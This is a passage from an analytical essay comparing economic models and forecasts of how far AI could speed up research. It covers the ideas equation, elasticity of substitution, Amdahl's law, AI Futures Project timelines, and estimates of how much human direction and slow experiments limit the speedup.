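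The estimate assumes that AI as good as the best researchers would cost about as much to run as AI does today. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity, leaving none for customers. The tasks behind the 500,000 figure came with instructions and a way to score the result, so the estimate leaves out the effort of deciding what to work on.

Chan, Winter and colleagues use nearly the same equation as MacAskill and Moorhouse, with the quality of AI software as A. They assume that AI does all the research, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Better software means more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. The pace of this loop depends on λ divided by β, which they call r. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

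MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy would give an r of only about 0.3, so a loop of this kind would fade. For AI software, Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, these imply that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

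This result rests on weak data. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1. The average λ is 1.4, which would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows, the opposite of the duplication that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume. Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. They add that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year. That warning also applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose forecast has research effort growing by 400% a year.

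Chan, Winter and colleagues name four frictions that could stop the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r measures. The second is the need for computing power and data, on which they call the evidence mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a loop that relies on software alone cannot take off, but nobody knows whether they have to. The third is tasks that are hard to automate, which could include the direction humans provide. The paper reports no measurements of which tasks will stay hard or how much they will matter. The fourth is time, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

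The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the problem of time more closely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which uses the same equation and also assumes that AI supplies all the labor. The usual mathematics treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, because developers must build and train each new system before it can help with the next. If the rounds took two years, then one, then six months, and kept halving, infinitely many would fit into four years and progress would become infinite. If no round can be shorter than three months, at most four fit into a year. Each round might still bring a bigger gain than the last, so progress could be extremely fast, but it could not become infinite in a finite time. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could shrink toward zero.

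### The AI Futures Project and 2027

These calculations begin once AI has replaced human researchers. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to forecast when that will happen. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed story in which AI goes from writing all of a company's code to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but most of them thought a later date more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

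The group's central milestone is now the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a stricter version of Cotra's parity, since the AI has to beat the best people in the world, not just the company's own staff.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reaches the milestone in two steps. AI first takes over all the coding, which lets a company set up experiments faster. But the company has limited computing power to run them, so faster coding helps less and less. AI then has to acquire "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Taste gets more out of each experiment, and it is also the ability that separates an autonomous researcher from a tool.

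After the milestone, AI improves its own taste, and the outcome depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With the model's median settings in December 2025, taste improved slightly too slowly. If nothing else were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings sped up. More chips and better coding also help, so some runs reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until the company has more computing power.

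The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the earlier one exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before that point. The earlier model also left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the group's August estimate at 70% to 90% of that pace, and states that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

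In November, the whole group moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say the biggest reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, from which they calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the settings used by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave that speedup less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Keeping only the simulations that match it gives a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods give later dates. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

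Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One method extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives a date of late 2027. Like any task-by-task rating, it doesn't account for who chooses the tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who broadly shares the group's concerns, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, is more doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. On one model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would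 speed up progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI. For AI to account for nearly all of the acceleration, researchers would have to work about seven times faster. Tadepalli calculates that a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree.

Even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself bring decades of progress in other sciences. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will also arrive before 2028, but Tadepalli objects that METR measured only AI research. Going beyond AI research may require data from other fields that AI cannot collect quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues see the same difficulty in biology, where feedback from the real world is slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. They accept that even generally superhuman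 AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, building supply chains for specialized materials, and complying with regulation take time.

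## Do growth models treat AI as a replacement for researchers or as a help to them?

MacAskill and Moorhouse add AI effort to human effort in a single total, so in their calculation an AI researcher fully replaces a human one. Some economists instead split research into tasks. In their models, AI can replace people in some tasks while people are still needed for the rest, so it is both a substitute for researchers and a complement to them. How much research speeds up then depends on how many tasks still need people and how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others.

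### Research as a range of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They model the economy's tasks as points on a line from 0 to 1. People can do any task, but capital, such as machines or computers, can do only the automated ones, where one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor.

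The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), determines how the tasks combine. It measures how strongly people switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in one input's relative price reduces its relative use by about 2%. If σ is 0, the inputs are used in fixed proportions, and more of one is useless without more of the other. A drug company with ten thousand candidate molecules and the capacity to test five of them is close to this case. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Economists compare complementary tasks to links in a chain, where the weakest limits the whole.

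Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1 partly because of the historical record. Joseph Zeira's 1998 model in effect set σ at 1, and it predicted that automation would keep raising both economic growth and the share of income going to owners of capital. But both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century.

With σ below 1, automating a task makes it cheap but also less important. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas. They also describe a case in which AI slows or even ends growth. If some steps of innovation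 still need human researchers, and AI makes it easier for rivals to take an inventor's market, firms may stop paying for those researchers.

### The ceiling set by human-only tasks

When some research tasks stay with people, this kind of model puts an exact limit on research input. Let s be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let r be the amount of work each task receives. Total research input R is

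R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ) across all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Before AI, researchers spread their time evenly, so every task gets r = 1 and R = 1. Now suppose AI can do every task outside the share s, and the amount of AI work grows without limit.

People leave the automated tasks, and the whole workforce concentrates on the rest. Each human-only task then gets 1/s times as much work as before, or ten times as much if s is 10%. The automated tasks get an enormous amount of work. But when σ is below 1 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and an enormous number raised to a negative power is nearly zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. Only the human tasks are left:

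R = (s × (1/s)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)) = s^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves that input to AI research cannot exceed this ceiling, however a company divides its researchers and computing power. Research input approaches the ceiling as AI work becomes abundant. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of research input before AI. The value of 0.61 is Tadepalli's central assumption.

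| Share of tasks that only people can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | about 370 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 | 10 billion |

The column for σ near 0 matches Amdahl's law in computing, which limits how much a program can gain from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence. The other columns are higher because plentiful automated work partly makes up for scarce human work, as when a team with unlimited simulations can choose its few experiments better. The wide range across each row seriously limits the formula's use in forecasting. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, a σ of 0.5 allows a hundredfold increase in research input and a σ of 0.8 allows a hundred-thousandfold one, and no economist knows σ for research that precisely.

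Much of the gain also comes from researchers moving to the tasks that AI cannot do. If each of those tasks kept its original staff, the ceiling would be s^(−σ/(1−σ)). For s = 10% and σ = 0.5, that is 10 instead of 100, and for σ near 0 there is almost no gain. This matters more for laboratory science than for software, because a programmer whose coding has been automated cannot quickly switch to running animal trials.

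Real research might never come near the ceiling. With s = 10% and σ = 0.5, AI that supplies ten times as much work as the human researchers raises research input 11-fold. That is the sum of the two workforces, so at this stage AI looks like a full replacement. A hundred times as much AI work raises research input 55-fold, a thousand times as much raises it 93-fold, and ten thousand times as much raises it 99-fold. The first tenfold increase in AI researchers raises research input far more than the last, so evidence that AI is now replacing researchers one for one would be a poor guide to what the millionth copy will add.

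If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, with a tenth of the tasks left to people, ten times as much AI work multiplies research by about eight, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by eight again. Above 1, research input eventually grows in step with AI work, and the human-only tasks stop limiting it. A project with σ above 1 could skip a step that only people can do and lose little, provided it did enough of everything else. This is plausible for some choices in research, such as running many small simulations instead of a few large ones, but much less plausible for steps like deciding what to study or checking that a drug is safe.

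The other way past the ceiling is for s to shrink. If s falls by a constant percentage each year, the ceiling rises by a larger constant percentage. For example, if AI takes over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by 56% a year. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow steadily in this way while approaching full automation without ever reaching it.

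### Models in which AI replaces researchers

The simplest replacement models set s to zero. In an ordinary economy, output can pay for more machines but not for more people. If AI can flexibly replace human labor, output can also buy AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, and standard models of research then predict growth that keeps getting faster. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments, treats this as a relatively strong argument because it follows from models that economists already used for other purposes.

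Models of AI research often simplify further by defining the research workforce as computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Ord points out that this describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence does not. He thinks this makes such models something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

Tadepalli objects to the same simplification from the opposite direction. If only the total amount of work matters, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and it would be just as odd to assume that enough copies of a weak AI equal a strong one.

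According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, standard models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. The author doubts this, because extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and then recombine the results. The author still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

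Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops to the usual account of growth. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. This result assumes that software research needs no people at all, so s is already zero in the sector that drives the rest. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

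Tadepalli's own model drops the assumption of full automation, and Tadepalli uses it to study how fast AI would need to improve. Within any task that AI can do, an hour of AI work replaces an hour of human work, adjusted for efficiency. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. AI can improve by becoming able to do more tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, which Tadepalli calls efficiency. The model holds the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed.

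If only AI's efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do limit total research output, as in the table. If only its capability improves, a fixed amount of AI work spreads over more tasks, and research output can never exceed the sum of what the people and the AI would produce. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both to improve quickly enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

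Tadepalli estimates AI capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task that would take an expert less time than the horizon and none that would take longer. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of lengths among METR's 96 tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, each doubling would raise the ceiling about tenfold. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that trend to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the model holds fixed.

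Each kind of improvement gets a score, and a score above 1 is enough to sustain an acceleration. Capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07, but both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulations. Both scores were above 1 in 49% of them, and only efficiency fell below 1 in 37%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only combine published estimates that are noisy and often out of date.

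In the simulations, σ also has very little effect on the outcome. Knowing it exactly would remove about 2% of the uncertainty, compared with 45% for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. With Tadepalli's other central figures, capability would still score about 1.35 if σ were 0, the value most favorable to bottlenecks, where tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. Even then, people lose their remaining tasks so quickly that the ceiling rises faster than research input can reach it.

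The weak point is the assumption that every research task has a length and that AI will reach each one in turn. Many research decisions are unlike METR's self-contained tasks. An experienced researcher might take an afternoon to decide which problem deserves the next six months, but a longer horizon does not guarantee that AI will make that decision well. If people deliberately keep the decision for themselves, as they do with a human-directed tool, s stops falling at some minimum and the ceiling stops rising. Tadepalli's model has no such minimum. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best humans only as a gain in efficiency.

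### Models in which people remain a weak link

Other economists use nearly the same mathematics and expect slow change. Charles Jones, who worked on the 2017 paper, and Christopher Tonetti model an economy that gradually automates both production and research, with σ below 1. Growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration, according to Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). The remaining tasks limit output even when machines do most tasks and improve rapidly.

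The gap between this result and a singularity within six years comes more from the models' assumptions about automation than from their structure. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the historical record, in which automation spread over decades, while Davidson and colleagues start with software research already automated. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, a model fitted to the past will underestimate the change. If AI takes over the easy tasks quickly and then slows down, the six-year figure will be far too short. Jones and Tonetti also measure economic output, so their 19% does not translate directly into years of scientific progress.

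*A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that desktop computer users now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. The essay still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth. The transistor comparison supports a σ below 1 for office work, but it comes from a period when computers could take over only narrow parts of a job, so it doesn't show how quickly s will fall now.

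There is also no reason to expect the same s in every science, since AI could do very different shares of a mathematician's work and a cancer biologist's. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, another member of the 2017 team, builds a model that links AI's abilities to research outcomes. It quantifies the "marginal returns to intelligence", the idea Amodei used to explain why even a country of geniuses would face limits. Jones proposes connecting AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in particular fields, which would be more useful than a single figure for science as a whole.

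### What the data say about computing power and labor

Few economists have tried to estimate σ from data on research itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. The two are substitutes if companies responded by shifting heavily toward computing power, and complements if companies kept roughly the same mix.

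Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends on how they count computing power. When they use the raw amount, σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. But leading models have grown, so an experiment on a model near their size now takes far more computing power than it did in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu instead count how many such experiments a company could run, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are almost perfect complements.

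Both estimates of σ measure how easily researchers and computing power for experiments can substitute for each other, not how easily AI can substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI replaces human researchers perfectly and ask whether a much larger workforce, human or artificial, would run short of computing power for experiments. If σ is well below 1, that shortage could stall even millions of autonomous AI researchers. If σ is above 1, they could make up for it by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Neither result shows how much research would slow if people had to choose the questions, so a σ of 2.58 is not evidence that AI can do research without human direction.

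The data also have serious gaps. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its released models, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this implies the number of large experiments never changed, and warn that their near-zero estimate could be badly wrong because of it. By contrast, a later estimate for OpenAI in the same year put experiments at about 90% of its research and development computing power and final training runs at 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio over time would.

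The finding that the two are substitutes is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu say their results stay similar when they change the method, but under a different calculation of the price of computing power, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. Tadepalli cites their wide range when choosing which values of σ to simulate, although Tadepalli's σ describes how research tasks substitute for each other. The central value of 0.61 comes from GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation, and such models use estimates of how capital replaces labor across the economy.

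### Measuring help instead of assuming replacement

Whitfill later joined Tom Cunningham of METR and seven other economists in a different approach, which doesn't require specifying exactly how people and AI combine. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. To answer this, they trace a gain through a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms.

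They put rough numbers on two of the steps. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency seems to require doubling research input. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research input, which works out at about 15% more research productivity per point.

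Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since programming agents came into use, based on how much AI engineers say the tools speed them up. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research input by only about half, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. By this estimate, AI is speeding up research but not yet enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. The estimate is rising, however, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

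The 9% figure measures how much AI helps people, since it comes from workers' own reports of how much more they get done with it. It can be high long before AI could replace any of them. These reports differ widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while an Anthropic survey found about fourfold. The other numbers are uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research input is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and algorithms are not improving faster to match, the loop is weaker than they estimate.

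Cunningham and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Tadepalli's, in which both conditions hold at the central estimates, though the efficiency condition holds only narrowly. But Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process is heading as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks toward zero, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop today, when people still do much of the work. Both can be right if AI keeps taking over tasks. If it stops while people still do some of them, the estimate of today's loop is the better guide.

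Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then fade. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to optimize only one. Even if that stage comes to need no computing power, the total falls by only half, and progress then depends on the other stage. They also list people as a possible bottleneck, if AI can help with some parts of research but lacks the taste needed for others. In a July 2026 note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their calculation very loose and a first draft.

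Better data would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly give some teams more research labor and others more computing power for experiments. The added labor could be AI instead of human to save money. More cheaply, the company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, σ would be low. Asking the same question about human direction and AI labor would produce data closer to what the forecasts need.

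An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Improving an algorithm is relatively easy for AI to learn because a computer can immediately check whether the new version is faster. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up its own improvement, so it could become very good at making training cheaper, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its usefulness in fields where results are slow and hard to verify grows no faster than before.

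## How much speedup remains if humans must direct the work?

Economic models limit research input when people must still do some of the tasks, but that limit depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. Amdahl's law, a simpler rule from computer engineering, requires only the share of research time that must stay human and how much faster AI does everything else.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward this rule in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, and it applies to research too. With h as the share of time that must stay human and s as the factor by which AI speeds up the rest, the law is

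speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people spent 10 of them choosing directions and checking results. If people still spend those 10 days and AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup cannot exceed 10. If people have to do 30 days of the work instead, the project takes 37 days with the same AI, a speedup of about 2.7.

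| Share of time that stays human | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little. Cutting the human share adds much more.

The effect is easy to underestimate when AI is very good at one visible part of a job. In *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, a tool that writes designs 20 times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.235 times, because writing takes a fifth of the total time. The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another, but in real projects some overlap, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it.

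### Adding experiments that nobody can hurry

Research also includes waiting. Let e be the share of time that goes to experiments which neither people nor AI can speed up:

speedup = 1 / (h + e + (1 − h − e)/s)

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 10 days of human direction, 40 days of experiments and 50 days of other work that AI could do instantly. With human-directed AI, the project takes 50 days, a speedup of 2. Autonomous AI also removes the 10 days of human direction, which leaves 40 days and a speedup of 2.5, only 25% higher.

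| Share of time spent on experiments (human share 10%) | Ceiling with human-directed AI | Ceiling with autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 9 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | none |

Autonomy therefore adds the most speedup in fields where experiments take little time. A mathematician has almost no experiments to wait for, so human direction is the main limit on the speedup. A biologist who has to wait for mice to age would finish only slightly sooner with an AI that needed no supervision.

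The gap could be smaller than in the table, because people can often think while an experiment runs. If all 10 days of human work fitted inside the 40 days of waiting, both kinds of project would finish at the same time. Better-designed experiments would also help both kinds, since a person can approve a better design as easily as a poor one.

Amdahl's law applies when every step must be finished before there is a result, but some kinds of progress are the sum of separate sources. The post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* treats AI progress this way, with about two fifths coming from software and the rest continuing at its old pace. After allowing for scarce computing power, it roughly guesses that tripling research labor with AI would speed up overall progress 1.6 times, and that a tenfold gain in labor would speed it up about 3.2 times. Adding the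 sources this way sets no fixed ceiling on the speedup, but the limit would be about 1.7 if every advance had to pass through the slow three fifths. For AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work, so that human help no longer matters, the post mentions estimates of a roughly 15-fold speedup but calls the figure very unclear.

### A one-time gain in the ideas equation

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an ideas equation to convert an increase in research effort into years of progress. With research effort growing fivefold a year, the equation gave more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

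Human-directed tools would instead change the equation's input by multiplying what each researcher gets done, and they would do this only once if the human share stayed fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work out this case, so the calculation below is not theirs, though it uses their equation and values.

Suppose research effort jumps by a factor M at the start of the decade and then goes on growing at its usual 4% a year. If technology A starts at 1, the equation has an exact solution after t years:

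A^2.4 = 1 + M^0.75 × (exp(0.03t) − 1)

An ordinary year of progress raises A by 1.25%, which raises A^2.4 by about 3%. The number of years of progress is therefore the natural logarithm of A^2.4, divided by 0.03. After ten years, exp(0.3) − 1 is about 0.35, and the steps are:

- **No gain (M = 1).** A^2.4 is 1.35, its logarithm is 0.3, and the decade brings 10 years of progress, as it should.
- **Tenfold gain (M = 10).** 10^0.75 is 5.62, so A^2.4 is 1 + 5.62 × 0.35 = 2.97. The logarithm is 1.09, which gives about 36 years.
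- **Hundredfold gain (M = 100).** 100^0.75 is 31.6, so A^2.4 is 12.06. The logarithm is 2.49, which gives about 83 years.

| One-time gain in effort | Speedup at the start | Progress in the first year | Speedup at the end of year 10 | Progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 | 5 years | 2.6 | 36 years |
| 100 times | 32 | 22 years | 3.5 | 83 years |

Most of the benefit comes early and then fades, because the researchers use up the easier ideas and their numbers grow no faster than before. If research effort instead grows fivefold every year, the increase keeps making up for the remaining ideas being harder.

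Making a century of progress in a decade would require a one-time gain of about 200 times. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 0.5% of the work. Assuming a sudden jump is also optimistic. If the tools improved steadily and reached a hundredfold gain only at the end of the decade, the total would be about 49 years of progress. None of these figures includes time spent waiting for experiments.

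By this calculation, human-directed AI could still be transformative. It would deliver 36 years of progress in ten, a 3.6-fold speedup sustained for a decade across the whole economy. That is well short of the forecasts that assume autonomous AI researchers.

### *The Novelty Bottleneck*

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning directly to Amodei's "country of geniuses". Liang asks how much human effort a task needs as it grows, if AI agents carry it out but people decide what they want.

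Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For some fraction of them, written ν (nu) and called the novelty fraction, the AI cannot reliably guess what the person wants. Human effort H then has four parts. People specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces that an agent can handle. Each part grows in proportion to the size of the task, so

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

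where the three constants are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI makes the constants smaller, but human effort keeps growing with the task unless all four numbers reach zero.

In Liang's simulations, when 30% of a task's decisions are novel, directing an AI takes 84% as much human effort as doing the task unaided. A more accurate agent that catches most of its own mistakes reduces this to 36%. When 80% of the decisions are novel, directing the weaker agent takes about twice as much effort as working unaided, because the person has to explain nearly everything and then fix what goes wrong.

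The simulations only illustrate the assumptions. Liang concedes that the growth of human effort in proportion to the task is "essentially bookkeeping", since the model fixes in advance how much effort each decision takes. The more interesting prediction is that human effort never passes through a middle stage where it still matters but grows more slowly than the task. Liang calls this the model's sharpest claim and the one most likely to be wrong. AI that learned during a task could need less explanation over time, and one high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions.

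Liang supposes that about 90% of the labor in science is routine execution, such as running assays and analyzing data, and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the last. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to about tenfold, which Liang notes is consistent with Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in 5 to 10 years.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Liang does not measure the 90% and 10% shares, and reaching the ceiling of ten would require the routine work to take no time. Liang considers a tenfold speedup of that work plausible, which would give an overall speedup of 5.3, or a century in about 19 years. Amodei's geniuses produce insights themselves, at 10 to 100 times human speed. Liang accepts that faster thinkers, though not additional ones, could get through a chain of insights sooner. If AI supplied the insights at ten times human speed and did the routine work instantly,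 the ceiling would be 100. The tenfold bound therefore holds only if the insights come at human speed, as they would if people had to supply them.

Liang also predicts that better AI makes the best team size smaller. Adding a person to a project divides the work further, but everyone then has to coordinate with one more colleague and fit in that colleague's output, which AI has made larger. The time to finish with n people is

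T = cE/n + βn + γτn

where c is the human effort per decision, τ is how much more output each person produces with AI, and β and γ are the costs of coordinating people and combining their output. In Liang's example, a project without AI finishes fastest with 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With AI that raises each person's output tenfold, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units. Liang chose the coordination costs, so the exact numbers mean little. The direction of the effect depends on output from different people being hard to combine, and if AI made combining it easier, γ would fall and larger teams would make sense again.

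### Finishing one project sooner or running more at once

In Liang's example, the project finishes only 1.8 times sooner, although AI has multiplied each person's output by ten. The rest of the gain comes from needing fewer people per project. The original 100 people could form more than five teams of 18 and complete ten times as many projects a year. Amodei made a similar point about office jobs in May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

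Suppose a biologist works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, or 2,000 hours. Each project takes 1,000 hours of work and 25 weeks of waiting for experiments. Without AI, the biologist completes two projects a year, and each takes about 50 weeks from start to finish if its work and waiting do not overlap.

If AI did 90% of the work almost instantly, the biologist would need only 100 hours per project and would have time for 20 projects a year, ten times as many as before. Each project would still take at least 27 weeks, so it would finish less than twice as fast as before. To finish 20 a year, the biologist would have to keep about 11 going at once and give each less than four hours a week.

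If the AI were autonomous, a single project would take 25 weeks instead of 27, but the number of projects would depend only on laboratories, materials and computing power, not on the biologist's hours. Because experiments are slow, autonomy would barely shorten each project, but it would let researchers pursue more questions at the same time. This matters most if the projects are independent. If each builds on the result of the last, the biologist can't run 20 together and completes about two a year with or without autonomous AI.

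People may also be unable to divide their attention among 11 projects. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise "fan-out". Olsen and Wood proposed that it is roughly the time a machine can work alone divided by the time it needs from its operator, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight, though other tasks may have no such plateau. One person can supervise more machines if the machines are more capable. In a search-and-rescue experiment reported in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not.

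By the same rule, if an AI works for four hours and then needs half an hour of a scientist's time, the scientist can supervise about eight AIs. If the AI becomes ten times faster but its assignments stay the same size, it finishes each one in 24 minutes, and the scientist cannot keep up with even one AI. Faster AI therefore helps only if people also give it larger assignments, which means letting it make more of the decisions along the way, until at some point it is no longer a tool.

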